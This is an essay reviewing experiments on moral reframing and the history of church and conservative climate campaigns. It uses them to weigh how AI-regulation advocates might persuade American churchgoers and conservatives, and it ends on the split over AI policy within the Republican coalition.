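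Advocates seldom fit their arguments to their audience's moral values unprompted. Feinberg and Willer (2015), in *From Gulf to Bridge*, asked 93 liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, with the chance of a $50 bonus for success. Only 9% appealed to a value that conservatives hold more strongly than liberals do. Another 34% contradicted such a value, for instance by telling readers that their religion should play no part in the law. Feinberg and Willer also asked 84 conservatives to persuade liberals that English should be the official language, and only 8% appealed to liberal values.

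Researchers usually take their list of values from moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists developed in the early 2000s. It has five:

- care, or protecting people from harm;
- fairness, or treating people justly;
- loyalty to one's own group;
- authority, which includes respect for leaders, duty and tradition;
- purity, or keeping the body and sacred things from contamination.

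In large surveys, liberals put more weight than conservatives on care and fairness, while conservatives put more weight than liberals on loyalty, authority and purity. A typical conservative may still care more about protecting people than about purity. *Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 3,455 participants, in which care and compassion was the top value of most liberals and most conservatives.

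Psychologists disagree about whether the Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures five separate things. It measures purity partly by asking how much God's approval matters to right and wrong, so a high purity score may partly show that someone is religious. Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein argue that people condemn impure acts because they see some harm in them, which would make purity a form of care. In the lecture notes *The Argument and Some Objections*, Butterfill asks why moral reframing seems to work if the evidence for moral foundations theory is weak. But Butterfill also cites research by Taciano Milfont and colleagues in which people's moral values partly explained their concern for the environment. Someone writing for a church can avoid much of this dispute by asking its members what they value.

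### The early experiments

Feinberg and Willer (2013), in *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, first examined 51 online videos and 232 newspaper opinion pieces to see what environmentalists were telling the public, and found that care was the most prominent of the five values. They then recruited 308 Americans through Craigslist and gave each one of three texts. The first described the destruction of nature and urged readers to protect it. The second was about contamination, with pictures of a smoggy city, a person drinking dirty water and a forest full of rubbish. The third was a history of neckties.

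Conservatives who read about contamination showed more concern for the environment than those who read either of the other texts, and their gap with liberals on general environmental attitudes almost disappeared. They also believed more strongly in global warming, though a gap with liberals remained. They supported environmental laws slightly more than the necktie readers did, but the difference was small enough that it could have been chance.

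The 2015 paper extended the method to other political issues and to liberal readers. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The health care experiment had 258 participants, the military spending experiment had 306, and the marriage experiment had 261.

| Position | Readers | Fitted message | Compared with | Difference in support (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
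| Obamacare | Conservatives | Purity | Fairness | 0.38 (0.03 to 0.72) |
| Universal health care | Conservatives | Purity | Fairness | 0.26 (−0.02 to 0.54) |
| High military spending | Liberals | Fairness | Loyalty and authority | 0.52 (0.18 to 0.86) |
| Same-sex marriage | Conservatives | Loyalty | Fairness | 0.58 (0.18 to 0.98) |
| Same-sex marriage | Conservatives | Loyalty | A history of skiing | 0.52 (0.02 to 1.02) |

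The comparison with the history of skiing is the most informative, since an argument fitted to people's values may look better than the usual one only because the usual one annoyed them. The loyalty article, which described same-sex couples as proud and patriotic Americans, raised conservatives' support by 0.52, about an eighth of the distance from 1 to 5. The average would rise by that much if 52 of 100 conservative readers moved up one step on every question and the rest didn't move. But the experiment was small, so the interval is wide, and the true effect could be as small as two readers in 100 moving up one step or as large as all 100 doing so.

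These "conservatives" were also fairly moderate. Both papers used samples that leaned left, and the figures are estimates for a person one standard deviation to the right of the sample's average. On a scale where 4 is moderate and 7 is very conservative, that person would score 4.9 in the marriage experiment and 4.4 in the 2013 experiment. It would be risky to assume that someone at 7, as many regular listeners of Steve Bannon may be, would react the same way.

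*Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?* (Kim, Hammond and Milfont, 2023) describes a 2016 experiment in which Christopher Wolsko and colleagues tested a patriotic environmental message. It told Americans to take pride in doing their civic duty and looking after the land they call home, while another message asked them to reduce harm to the environment. The patriotic message narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives in their conservation plans, climate attitudes and donations. Jacobs, in *How to Appeal to a Conservative's Inner Conservationist*, quotes the researchers' view that such appeals may have "consistent positive effects", but later results have been inconsistent.

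### Who delivers the message

Feinberg and Willer suggested another explanation for their 2013 result. Conservatives who read about contamination may have trusted the message because they assumed its author was a fellow conservative.

Hurst and Stern (2020) tested both explanations in two experiments on fossil fuels. Their conservative message praised patriotic companies and promised to cut ties with terrorist nations. Their liberal message accused corporations of unfairly exploiting the environment. The researchers told participants that the message came from a liberal, a conservative or a nonpartisan organisation. Conservatives responded better to the conservative message, especially when it seemed to come from a conservative organisation.

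Ohio State University's *How to talk about the environment with people of either political leaning* (2020) reports an experiment in which 49% of conservatives who read the conservative message from a conservative organisation said they were now more likely to support moving away from fossil fuels, compared with 29% of those who read the liberal message from a liberal organisation. Both the message and the messenger differed, so the 20-point gap doesn't measure the effect of either alone. It also depends on people's own reports of having changed their minds. Kim and colleagues add that Hurst and Stern found little effect on what conservatives planned to do or whether they wanted to learn more.

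The conservative message didn't put liberals off, so a campaign can use it in public without much fear of losing its existing supporters. It is less certain that the campaign also needs a conservative messenger, because Kim and colleagues cite two other experiments in which matching the source to the audience's politics made no difference. If Hurst and Stern are right, any effect the evangelicals' letter to President Trump had probably came as much from who signed it as from how they phrased it.

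### Failed replications and larger tests

Kim and colleagues ran an experiment with 705 American adults, and published their plan beforehand so that they couldn't choose a flattering analysis later. Participants read a short appeal to protect the environment. Some versions added loyalty, authority or purity, and one added nothing. Conservatives planned to do less than liberals to help the environment through actions such as composting or reusing grocery bags, and none of the added values narrowed that gap. The added values also didn't make conservatives more willing to receive information about protecting the environment.

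This result is evidence against adding a few moral phrases to a plain appeal, but it is weaker evidence against making a full argument from conservative values. The best estimate is that the purity message widened the gap slightly, but only 30% of the sample was conservative, and the results don't rule out that the message closed about half the gap. Other attempts to replicate the early findings have had mixed results. Kim and colleagues report that Crawford failed to reproduce one of Wolsko's main results in 2018, while Çavdar reproduced the 2013 purity result in Turkey in 2021.

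Larger studies suggest that no short message changes climate opinion much. Across 76 experiments with about 76,000 Americans in total, interventions meant to change climate attitudes moved them by an average of 0.08 standard deviations. The average person who received an intervention ended up more concerned than roughly 53% of those who did not. The type of intervention made no significant difference.

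Madalina Vlasceanu led a test of eleven approaches to climate messaging, with more than 59,000 participants in 63 countries. The approach that appealed to loyalty, authority and purity was not the most effective at raising belief in climate change, support for climate policies or willingness to share information. None of the eleven got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees. An average over 63 countries is weak evidence about American conservatives, but Vlasceanu's advice for talking to people who are unsure about climate change doesn't depend on those three values. In Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024), she recommends discussing local effects, what their children will face within a couple of decades, and what people can achieve together.

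Robb Willer, who ran the early experiments with Feinberg, has since helped test the ten most-cited climate messaging strategies against one another. Reinhart and Pobis (2026) report in *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* that several strategies shifted the attitudes of both Democrats and Republicans, but even the most effective, an appeal to scientific consensus, moved beliefs by only a few percentage points. None of the strategies made people more willing to donate. Willer said he was open to finding that psychological techniques don't help and that researchers should work on something else.

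Reinero and colleagues may have found one reason for the mixed results, though their paper has not yet been peer-reviewed. Most earlier researchers had guessed people's values from their politics. When Reinero and colleagues matched a climate message to the value each participant ranked highest, concern and policy support rose modestly across the political spectrum. Mismatched messages backfired among moderates and conservatives. *Green and good* (2025) also reports that readers found a climate message less effective when its moral frame didn't match their values. An advocate who appeals to purity because the audience votes Republican might therefore do worse than one who talks about protecting children.

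### Messages about AI and other new technology

*Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) covers topics closer to AI. It reports three experiments with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 American adults, the first on crime surveillance and the other two on algorithms that help companies choose whom to hire. Some participants read a moral argument against the technology, for example that it was biased and harmful. Others read a practical argument that it was expensive and inefficient. A control group read a neutral description.

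The moral and practical arguments were about equally persuasive. They increased opposition by between 0.42 and 0.78 standard deviations, which would make the average reader more opposed than roughly 66% to 78% of the control group. Kodapanakkal and colleagues didn't tailor the arguments to liberals or conservatives, so the result shows that moral language can persuade people, but not that it has to match their politics. In *Messages about harms of fossil fuels increase support for renewables*, Gustafson, Goldberg and colleagues (2023) similarly found that messages about these harms worked with or without a moral emphasis.

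As a side effect, the moral case made readers more likely to see the issue as a matter of right and wrong, while the practical case made them less likely to. In the hiring experiment that tested willingness to compromise, readers of the moral case were more likely than the others to support a candidate who refused to negotiate. They also conceded slightly less than the control group in a bargaining game played for real money.

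This could cause trouble in Congress, where an AI bill will probably need votes from both parties. Voters who have come to see superintelligence as an idol may not forgive a senator who settles for mandatory testing. Campaigners for a permanent ban might welcome that firmness, but those seeking a modest bill would do better to include practical arguments.

In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich had more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks increased concern about those risks without reducing concern about present harms. The experiments didn't compare appeals to different moral values, but the result should reassure a pastor who fears that talk of extinction will distract people from the harm chatbots do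 to children. AE Studio's account of its meetings with Republicans is much weaker evidence, because no similar group of lawmakers heard a different pitch.

Messages about hiring algorithms moved opinion several times further than the average attempt to change climate attitudes. This may be because Americans have heard for decades what their party thinks about climate change but few had firm views on hiring algorithms, although the experiments also differed in other ways. Opinion on AI is probably somewhere in between, because the parties already differ over it but majorities of both think it is developing too fast.

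If opinions about AI are easy to change, opponents can change them too. Rode and Ditto (2021) note that conservatives and liberals both supported the Green New Deal, a package of climate policies, when it was new, but that conservatives later turned against it. Feinberg and Willer's participants gave their opinions right after reading one side of an argument. A Republican who reads that AI threatens children will soon hear that regulating AI helps China, so the effect of the first message may not last.

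Reframing may also be less needed on AI than on climate, because most Republicans already want more regulation. Advocates need those voters to write to Congress or choose a candidate over the issue, and the evidence that reframing leads people to act is poor. *The Behavioral Impact of Moral Appeals* (2026), a meta-analysis, describes the evidence that moral appeals change behaviour as mixed. A 2013 study by Kidwell, Farmer and Hardesty, which the 2015 paper cites, is more encouraging. Messages about loyalty, authority and purity made conservatives more likely to recycle, and the effect lasted for 14 weeks, although recycling is easier than voting against one's own party.

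An advocacy group could test this by randomly giving conservative churchgoers a stewardship argument for a law requiring AI models to be tested, a plain argument for the same law, or an unrelated article. A month later, it could check who had contacted Congress. A focus group would be far too small. Kodapanakkal and colleagues calculated that they needed about 500 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.18 standard deviations, and the average attempt to change climate attitudes has less than half that effect.

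### Whether reframing is manipulation

An atheist who quotes Genesis to win votes for an AI bill could seem to be using believers. Bownds (2016) quotes an article on moral reframing that concedes many people may find it off-putting to endorse values they don't hold. Critics could also worry that moral arguments may escape close scrutiny because they appeal to gut feelings, as Feinberg and Willer's 2015 paper suggests.

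In the paper's health care experiment, the purity article argued that leaving people uninsured means more unclean, infected and diseased Americans. It made conservatives more favourable to Obamacare, but it did so by encouraging disgust at the sick. A Christian who believes that every person is made in the image of God has good reason to reject such an argument, even for a policy that would help sick people.

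Defenders of reframing reply that it can appeal to reasons people already hold. Stanford News (2015) quotes Willer saying that morality can be a bridge when advocates connect a position to their audience's deepest convictions. A Christian who believes that God will hold people accountable for how they care for creation already has a reason to oppose reckless AI development, and that reason is just as good if an atheist points it out. The philosopher John Rawls defended arguing from other people's beliefs without claiming to share them, provided the speaker is sincere and doesn't try to manipulate anyone.

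To be sincere, an appeal to an audience's values must also make true claims and be open about what the group wants. In the military spending experiment, liberals seem to have changed their views because the article persuaded them that the armed forces help poor people get ahead. That is a good reason to support military spending if it is true, but if it is false, the article misled them, however well it fitted their values. Similarly, a group that asks a congregation to support AI safety testing should tell them if it also wants to halt AI development.

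Another way to avoid manipulation is to let people work out their own reasons. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, tested 17 ways of encouraging climate advocacy. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) describes one exercise in which participants wrote about patriotic reasons for protecting the environment. A pastor could similarly ask a study group what stewardship requires of people who build AI. Some members might answer that God wants AI built faster, and a pastor who asked honestly would have to listen to them.

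## What environmental campaigns among churches and conservatives achieved

Climate campaigns are the closest precedent for asking American churches and conservatives to support limits on an industry. In experiments, a lecture or advertisement from someone the audience trusted often made them more concerned about climate change. National campaigns achieved much less, partly because other religious leaders opposed them or said nothing.

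### Lynn White's charge and the stewardship reply

The argument over Christianity and the environment goes back to *The Historical Roots of Our Ecologic Crisis* (White, 1967), an article in *Science* by a historian of medieval technology. White argued that Western Christianity had taught people to treat nature as theirs to exploit. Pagans hesitated to fell trees or dam streams because they believed these had guardian spirits. Christians stopped believing in the spirits, and they read in Genesis 1:28 that God had given humanity dominion over every living thing. White concluded that Christianity "bears a huge burden of guilt" for environmental damage. He thought more science and technology wouldn't help until people found a new religion or rethought the old one, and he proposed Francis of Assisi as a patron saint for ecologists.

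White's history is open to challenge, since people cleared forests in ancient China and the officially atheist Soviet Union diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea. But many theologians felt they had to answer him. They pointed to Genesis 2:15, where God puts Adam in the garden to work it and take care of it, and they read dominion as the role of a steward who answers to God. Pope John Paul II called human lordship over creation "not absolute, but ministerial", according to the University of Exeter, and Pope Francis later wrote that dominion properly means responsible stewardship.

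The evangelical writer Francis Schaeffer replied to White's article in *Pollution and the Death of Man* (1970), which reprints it. Schaeffer wanted Christians to care for nature, but much of the book criticizes paganism. Inhabiting the Anthropocene's *The Historical Roots of Our Ecologic Crisis* (2014) recommends the book to anyone who wants to understand why many evangelicals now reject environmentalism as a false religion. So from early on, evangelicals had a reason to protect nature but also to distrust many of the people already protecting it.

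Churches taught stewardship widely, but it doesn't seem to have mattered much to most members. *An (Un)Holy Trinity*, a study of climate distress, cites Arbuckle's conclusion that there is "little evidence that stewardship beliefs hold prominence" in Christian traditions. In The Daily Climate's *Has there been a “greening” of Christianity?*, the political scientist David Konisky reports that American Christians had, if anything, become less concerned about the environment over two decades. Politics may affect environmental concern more than faith does. In *An (Un)Holy Trinity*, believers and non-believers differed in their climate distress, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for left-right political leaning.

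### The Evangelical Climate Initiative

On 8 February 2006, 86 evangelical leaders launched the Evangelical Climate Initiative in Washington. Resilience's *Evangelical leaders join global warming initiative* (2006) lists among them the presidents of 39 evangelical colleges, leaders of the Salvation Army, and Rick Warren, a megachurch pastor and best-selling author. The leaders declared that people were causing climate change, that the poor would suffer most from it, and that Christian morality required urgent action. Christianity Today's *The New Climate Coalition* (2006) reported that they also asked for a law limiting carbon dioxide emissions. *Faith-based statements on Climate Change* reproduces the preamble, which refers to evangelicals' commitment to the sanctity of human life, so readers who opposed abortion could see climate policy as another way to save lives.

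The National Association of Evangelicals did not endorse the statement. Before the launch, 22 prominent evangelicals had written to ask it not to. The group included James Dobson, a broadcaster, and Richard Land, who then led the ERLC, the Southern Baptists' policy agency. They wrote that evangelicals disagreed about global warming, and that loving God and respecting his creation did not oblige anyone to take a position on it. They also worried that the subject would distract from missions and evangelism.

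Polling gave supporters some reason for optimism. Christianity Today (2006) reported an Ellison Research poll in which 49% of politically conservative evangelicals agreed that people were causing global warming and should start dealing with it immediately. Jim Ball ran the Evangelical Environmental Network, the group behind the initiative. He noted that these evangelicals had said so before any of their leaders called the problem serious, and predicted that once evangelicals were convinced, the other numbers would "shoot right up".

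Richard Cizik, the National Association of Evangelicals' chief lobbyist, was the best-known evangelical in Washington to campaign on climate change. In 2007 Dobson and other conservatives complained to the association's board that he was drawing attention away from abortion and marriage, but the board kept him. He resigned in December 2008, after saying in a radio interview that he was coming to accept civil unions for same-sex couples. The interview was the immediate cause, but his climate work had already made him enemies, and a lobbyist for forty denominations can't easily survive a second controversy when many of their members are still angry about the first. The climate campaign lost its best-placed advocate when he left.

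Opponents also argued from theology. In 2006 the Interfaith Stewardship Alliance, which soon became the Cornwall Alliance, published *A Call to Truth, Prudence, and Protection of the Poor*, reprinted in a U.S. Senate hearing record. Its lead author was the theologian Calvin Beisner, and his co-authors included an economist and a climate scientist. The alliance believed that God gave people dominion to develop the earth's resources, and that free markets do this best. It expected human emissions to cause only mild warming. It argued that limits on emissions would make energy more expensive and hurt poor people most, because they need cheap power for clean water, cooking and hospitals. It concluded that Christians who cared about the poor should help them grow richer, so that they could cope with any change in the climate.

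The concern for the poor is a good one, and supporters of emission limits have to answer it, either by exempting poor countries or by paying for cleaner power there. But the alliance's conclusion depends on its claim that warming will be mild, which most climate scientists reject. If the scientists are right, the poor will lose more from floods and failed harvests than they gain from cheap coal. Both sides used the word "stewardship", but neither could settle from scripture how much warming would hurt the poor.

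In *Hot Damned America*, McCammack writes that evangelical leaders ended up with two "irreconcilable positions" and very little productive discussion between them. In June 2007, Southern Baptist messengers adopted a resolution on global warming that warned of the economic cost of limiting emissions. In 2009, the House of Representatives passed a bill to limit emissions, but the Senate never voted on it.

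Ball's prediction failed. WWRN's *Study: Katharine Hayhoe is successfully convincing doubtful evangelicals* cites a 2008 survey in which 44% of evangelicals and 64% of other Americans thought human activity was the main cause of global warming. In 2011 only 27% of white evangelicals believed scientists agreed about it. Ball had expected evangelicals to follow their leaders, but their leaders had come out on both sides. Veldman and her co-authors call white evangelical Protestants the country's most sceptical major religious group on climate change and stress the group's place in the Republican coalition.

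### Laudato Si' and the American church

In June 2015 Pope Francis published *Laudato Si'*, the first encyclical about the environment. He cited the scientific consensus on climate change and called addressing the problem a moral duty. A pope has far more authority over Catholics than the 86 evangelical signatories had over other evangelicals, so the encyclical was a better test of what religious authority can do.

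*Pope's Encyclical Did Not Raise Broad Public Concern Over Climate Change*, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, summarises a study by Nan Li and colleagues, who interviewed 1,381 American adults by telephone in the week before the encyclical's release and 1,374 in the two weeks after. Liberals who had heard of the encyclical were more concerned about the climate than liberals who hadn't, while conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than other conservatives. Catholics showed the same pattern as everyone else. Conservative Catholics who knew of the encyclical also thought the pope less credible on the subject than those who didn't.

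Li's team concluded that the encyclical had "backfired" with conservatives. That may be too strong, because people with firm opinions follow the news more closely and were probably more likely to hear of the encyclical. To check this, the researchers interviewed the same 602 people before and after the release. The 175 who first heard of it between the two interviews did not become significantly more polarised about the climate, although a small effect could go undetected in a group that size. Conservatives in this group did lower their rating of the pope's credibility. There is good evidence that the encyclical failed to persuade conservatives in its first weeks, but weaker evidence that it drove them further away.

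Later studies found some effect on people who were open to the message. *Exposure to the Pope's Climate Change Message Activated Convinced Americans* reports that Francis moved some people who already accepted climate change to take up certain kinds of activism. Pacific Standard's *The Lasting Effects of Pope Francis' Climate Change Edict* describes a May 2016 experiment in which Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues showed a photograph of the pope to half of 1,212 American adults. Those who saw it were more likely to regard climate change as a moral issue, and the shift was especially strong among Republicans. But people can see climate change as a moral issue and still oppose laws to address it. *Pope Francis, climate message, and meat tax* reports that in Italy, invoking the pope did not raise Catholics' support for taxing meat and may have slightly lowered it among the most religious.

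Few American Catholics heard about the pope's encyclical *Laudato Si'* in church. In a mid-July 2015 survey, 40% of American Catholics said they were aware of it, and 23% of those had heard about it at Mass, which is about 9% of all American Catholics.

US Catholic bishops rarely wrote about climate change in their diocesan papers. Sabrina Danielsen, Daniel DiLeo and Emily Burke collected 12,077 columns that 201 bishops published in these official papers between June 2014 and June 2019. In *Study: Most US Catholic bishops kept silent on Francis' climate change push* (Religion News Service, 2021), they report that only 93 columns, or 0.8%, mentioned climate change, and that 53 bishops wrote those 93 columns. Nearly half of the 93 did not refer to church teaching on climate change, and nine named a specific climate policy, such as the Paris Agreement.

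Even when the bishops wrote about *Laudato Si'*, they usually didn't mention climate change. Newswise reports that they discussed the encyclical in 211 columns, of which 59 mentioned climate change and 59 mentioned abortion. The encyclical itself mentions climate change 24 times and abortion once. Danielsen and her co-authors suspect that many bishops played down teaching that conflicted with conservative politics, but they acknowledge that they can't prove this from their data, and that a bishop may have addressed the climate in other ways.

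The US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) counts more than 110 statements by American bishops on the encyclical *Laudato Si'*, and its staff gave Congress and the White House four briefings, three of them within a day of the encyclical's release. Most bishops, however, wrote nothing about climate change for their own people. Dioceses were also slow to change how they used their money and property. A Reuters review, carried by Inquirer News as *Defying Pope's calls for climate action, US bishops cling to fossil fuels*, found that no American diocese had announced giving up its fossil fuel assets and that at least a dozen were leasing land to drillers. According to America Magazine, 24 of nearly 180 dioceses have since joined the Vatican's programme for putting *Laudato Si'* into practice.

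### Stewardship messages and an evangelical scientist

Researchers have also tested messages on believers directly. *Green as the gospel* (Shin and Preston, 2021) reports three studies, with nearly 1,400 participants in total, on whether beliefs about stewardship and dominion affect concern about the climate. In a survey of 292 people, those who believed in stewardship were more concerned and those who believed in dominion were less so. This could simply mean that environmentalists prefer the word "stewardship", so Shin and Preston then ran two experiments. The University of Illinois News Bureau describes them in *Study: Messages of stewardship affect Christians' attitudes about climate change*.

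In one experiment, 588 people read an article that used real Bible passages to argue for stewardship, a similar article that argued for dominion, or an article on an unrelated topic. Religious participants who read about stewardship were more concerned about climate change than the others. In a second experiment, 498 people read about the pope's encyclical, his views on birth control, or something unrelated. Reading about the encyclical increased belief in climate change and the sense that it was a moral issue, but the effect depended on whether readers liked the pope.

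The stewardship article raised concern, but the dominion article did not similarly reduce it. That should reassure pastors who worry that bringing up Genesis will start an argument they lose. But participants answered immediately after reading, and Shin and Preston measured attitudes, not donations or votes. In the climate debate, churchgoers could also hear both interpretations of dominion, sometimes from people they trusted equally.

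A longer message from a fellow believer has produced larger changes. Katharine Hayhoe is a climate scientist at Texas Tech University and an evangelical. *Assessing the Influence of an Educational Presentation on Climate Change Beliefs* (Webb and Hayhoe, 2017), co-written by her father, Doug Hayhoe, surveyed 88 students at an evangelical college before and after they heard her lecture. The students heard her in person, watched a recording, or watched a version without her answers to common misconceptions. About half were conservatives and Republicans. Afterwards, 48% were more certain that global warming was happening, 52% were more worried about it and 55% gave it a higher priority, according to WWRN. All three versions worked about equally well.

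Hayhoe, Bloom and Webb repeated the study at three evangelical institutions in New York, Texas and Canada (*Changing Evangelical Minds on Climate Change*, 2019). At Dallas Baptist University, the share of students who thought global warming was happening rose from 51% to 87% (Physics World, *Evangelical source changes evangelical minds on climate*, 2019). When students there took the survey again a month later, most of the gains had lasted. Students who saw a version of the lecture without its Christian content changed their minds just as much, except on a question about Christian responsibility.

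Doug Hayhoe thinks the lecture worked because the college had vouched for the speaker by inviting her. He suggested that a scientist who wasn't an evangelical might do as well if a church or Christian university hosted the talk. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it. Every student watched at an evangelical institution, so the study can't show whether clear facts would have worked as well elsewhere. The published summaries also mention no group that skipped the lecture, so some students may have given the answers they thought their teachers wanted. The Christian Post published a sceptical reply that raised the question of what would happen if evangelical students heard more than one side.

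### Advertising to Republicans

Matthew Goldberg and colleagues at Yale tested whether such messages still work when people see them alongside other online content. They chose two competitive congressional districts, one near St. Louis and one near Atlanta, and randomly selected which postcodes would receive online advertisements. For a month in the summer of 2019, people in the selected postcodes saw an average of about seven videos each. The speakers were Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman; Jerry Taylor, the Republican head of a centrist think tank; Katharine Hayhoe; and a retired Air Force general, who talked about military bases at risk from rising seas. The team surveyed 1,600 people beforehand and a different 1,600 afterwards, 540 of whom were Republicans. The Journalist's Resource gives the results.

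| Belief about global warming | Republicans without the ads | Republicans with the ads |
|---|---|---|
| It is real | 33% | 40% |
| Humans cause it | 19% | 29% |
| It will harm future generations | 25% | 41% |

If the Republicans split evenly between the two groups, each group had only about 270 of them, so chance could explain the seven-point gap in the first row but is unlikely to explain the sixteen-point gap in the last. The researchers had helped make the videos, and they didn't measure how long the effect lasted or test the ads in strongly Republican districts. They also warned that changing beliefs about the climate doesn't always change support for policies. They didn't show the same facts from liberal speakers, so the experiment can't show how much the choice of speakers mattered. It is still the best evidence that a campaign can reach Republicans outside a laboratory.

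### End-times belief and trust in God's control

Some believers may resist climate policy because they expect the world to end soon. In *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance*, Barker and Bearce (2013) reasoned that people who expect Christ's return have less reason to make sacrifices now for benefits in the distant future. In their survey, people who believed in the Second Coming were less likely to support action against global warming. Barker and Bearce reported that 76% of Republicans held this belief, and inferred that climate laws would meet stiff resistance (quoted in Society of Environmental Journalists, 2013).

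The survey question makes the result hard to interpret. It asked whether global warming requires immediate government action to prevent devastation and catastrophic loss of life for future generations. *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?*, published in Religion Dispatches, criticizes the question for combining several claims. A respondent could disagree because he doubted global warming, distrusted the government or thought there was no hurry, and none of these reasons need involve the Second Coming. The critic had spent 14 months interviewing conservative Christians about the climate and the end times.

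A 2011 poll in Robin Veldman's *The Gospel of Climate Skepticism* also suggests that people can believe in both the end times and climate change. Among white evangelicals, 67% took recent natural disasters as evidence of the end times and 52% took them as evidence of climate change. The figures add up to 119%, so at least 19% must have taken the disasters as evidence of both.

There is better evidence about a related belief, that God controls what happens to the earth. *Telling Americans God is In Control of Earth's Future Saps Their Concern* describes an experiment in which more than 3,300 adults read one of two invented articles, or no article. One article said religious scholars agree that God controls the earth's future, and the other said they agree that humans do. Reminding people of God's control reduced their concern about climate change. A pastor who tells anxious people that God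 is in control of AI may reduce their concern as well as their anxiety, unless he adds that God expects them to act. The end-times argument should matter less for AI than for the climate, because someone who expects Christ to return within fifty years can still fear what AI will do in the next five.

### What carries over to AI

Believers and conservatives will listen to a warning about a technical subject when it comes from someone they trust. The lectures and the advertisements support this, although neither study proves that a trusted speaker was necessary. As with climate change, most people must rely on experts to understand AI, and few of those experts belong to conservative churches. But climate scientists largely agree on the main facts, while AI experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. A Christian computer scientist giving an honest lecture would have to explain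 that disagreement, and might change fewer minds. Since the Christian content made little difference to Katharine Hayhoe's audiences, a church could also invite a secular researcher and have its pastor introduce them.

The strongest evidence concerns local clergy. Even with an encyclical to cite, three-quarters of American bishops never mentioned climate change in a column. Disbelief explains only part of this silence. A 2025 study by Stylianos Syropoulos and Gregg Sparkman, described in Boston College's *Climate silence*, found that most Christian leaders in the United States accept climate change but tend to keep quiet about it. ScienceBlog reports that more than 80% of evangelical and fundamentalist leaders accepted that humans contribute to climate change. Sparkman had expected leaders to stay silent mainly when their congregations were more conservative than they were, but silence was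 common either way.

Something similar could happen with AI. More than a third of Protestant pastors told Lifeway that they were ignoring or avoiding it, and a letter from Pope Leo will not reach many Catholics if priests don't mention it. The US bishops' new AI task force is only modest evidence that priests will, since the conference was also active in Washington after *Laudato Si'*. But AI should be easier to raise in church than climate change. A pastor can begin with the chatbot on a teenager's phone, and he doesn't have to tell anyone to drive less or question a job at an oil refinery. He may find it harder to move from the chatbot to the risk of losing control of AI.

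Timing probably matters too, though the evidence is less direct. When evangelical leaders launched their initiative in 2006, many Republicans already saw climate change as a Democratic issue. *Exposure to the Pope's Climate Change Message Activated Convinced Americans* cites research that found signals from political leaders best predicted American opinion on the climate between 2002 and 2010. In The Christian Science Monitor's *GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change*, Inglis said that in his early years in Congress he knew only that Al Gore wanted action on the climate, and "that was the end of the inquiry for me". The Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization* attributes part of the partisan divide to liberals' own advocacy.

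Neither party has an established position on AI, so a conservative who hears about AI risk today is less likely than Inglis was to stop listening because of who else is worried. That advantage may not last, because the parties are already moving apart in the polls.

Organised opposition hurt the climate campaign, but the evidence doesn't show how much money mattered. None of the studies compares places where opponents spent heavily with places where they didn't, and the 22 evangelicals who wrote to the National Association of Evangelicals needed only their reputations. Energy companies and AI companies both have plenty to spend. The AI industry may be easier to criticise, because a few famous executives own or run most of it, whereas nearly everyone burns fuel. Populists who dislike Silicon Valley already have someone to blame, which climate campaigners in conservative churches mostly lacked.

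AI also changes much faster than the climate. Evangelicals took 36 years after Schaeffer's book to demand a law, and when the Senate bill failed in 2010, there was still time for other policies. The Hugging Face break-in, the executives' calls for a slower pace and the White House accord all came within three months in 2026. Events like these may persuade churchgoers more than lectures do. But if a denomination studies a question for two years before voting, companies may already have built the system it was discussing.

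## The dispute over AI policy inside the American right

Republicans who want limits on AI share their party with many of the investors who pay for its development. In 2025 these Republicans twice helped stop Congress from overriding state AI laws. But they have passed no federal limits on how companies develop advanced AI, and the White House has usually sided with the investors. The concession they win most often is an exemption for laws that protect children.

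### What each side brings

The tech right brings money and people who understand AI. Mitchell reports that Marc Andreessen, a former Democrat, gave millions to Trump's 2024 campaign after President Biden tried to regulate large technology companies. Sriram Krishnan, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, became senior White House AI adviser under David Sacks, also an investor. The government needs such expertise, and few people in churches or family policy groups have it.

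Investors also promise growth and a victory over China. Rouhandeh's *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (2026) reports that the administration has bet its economic programme on the AI industry. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House wrote that America was in a race for "global dominance" in AI and offered the plan as a roadmap for winning it (Wilson Center, *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year*, 2026).

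Populists and social conservatives bring voters to the American right. They have their own media, including Steve Bannon's podcast, War Room. They also hold state offices, so they can pass state laws without waiting for the federal government.

Investors can leave the alliance more easily than these voters can. Andreessen has already changed parties once, and the political network he funds also supports Democrats. A churchgoer who votes Republican because of abortion is unlikely to switch parties over AI policy. Republican leaders therefore probably risk less by disappointing her on AI than by disappointing investors.

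The two groups had fallen out before AI regulation became an issue. The UnPopulist's *The Deep Fracture Between Tech Oligarchs and White Working Class Nativists*, by a critic of both, describes their quarrel over visas for skilled workers. Elon Musk wanted American companies to recruit the best engineers from anywhere, while Bannon wanted Americans to have those jobs.

### Bannon's case and the investors' case

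Bannon says Trump has given power to people who reject what Trump's voters believe. New Lines Magazine's *Steve Bannon and Elon Musk Are Battling for the Soul of Trumpism* quotes him calling Musk, Andreessen and similar billionaires "completely atheistic" and complaining, "We've turned the nation over to them." He thinks they want to merge humans with machines, and he expects their rule to resemble feudalism.

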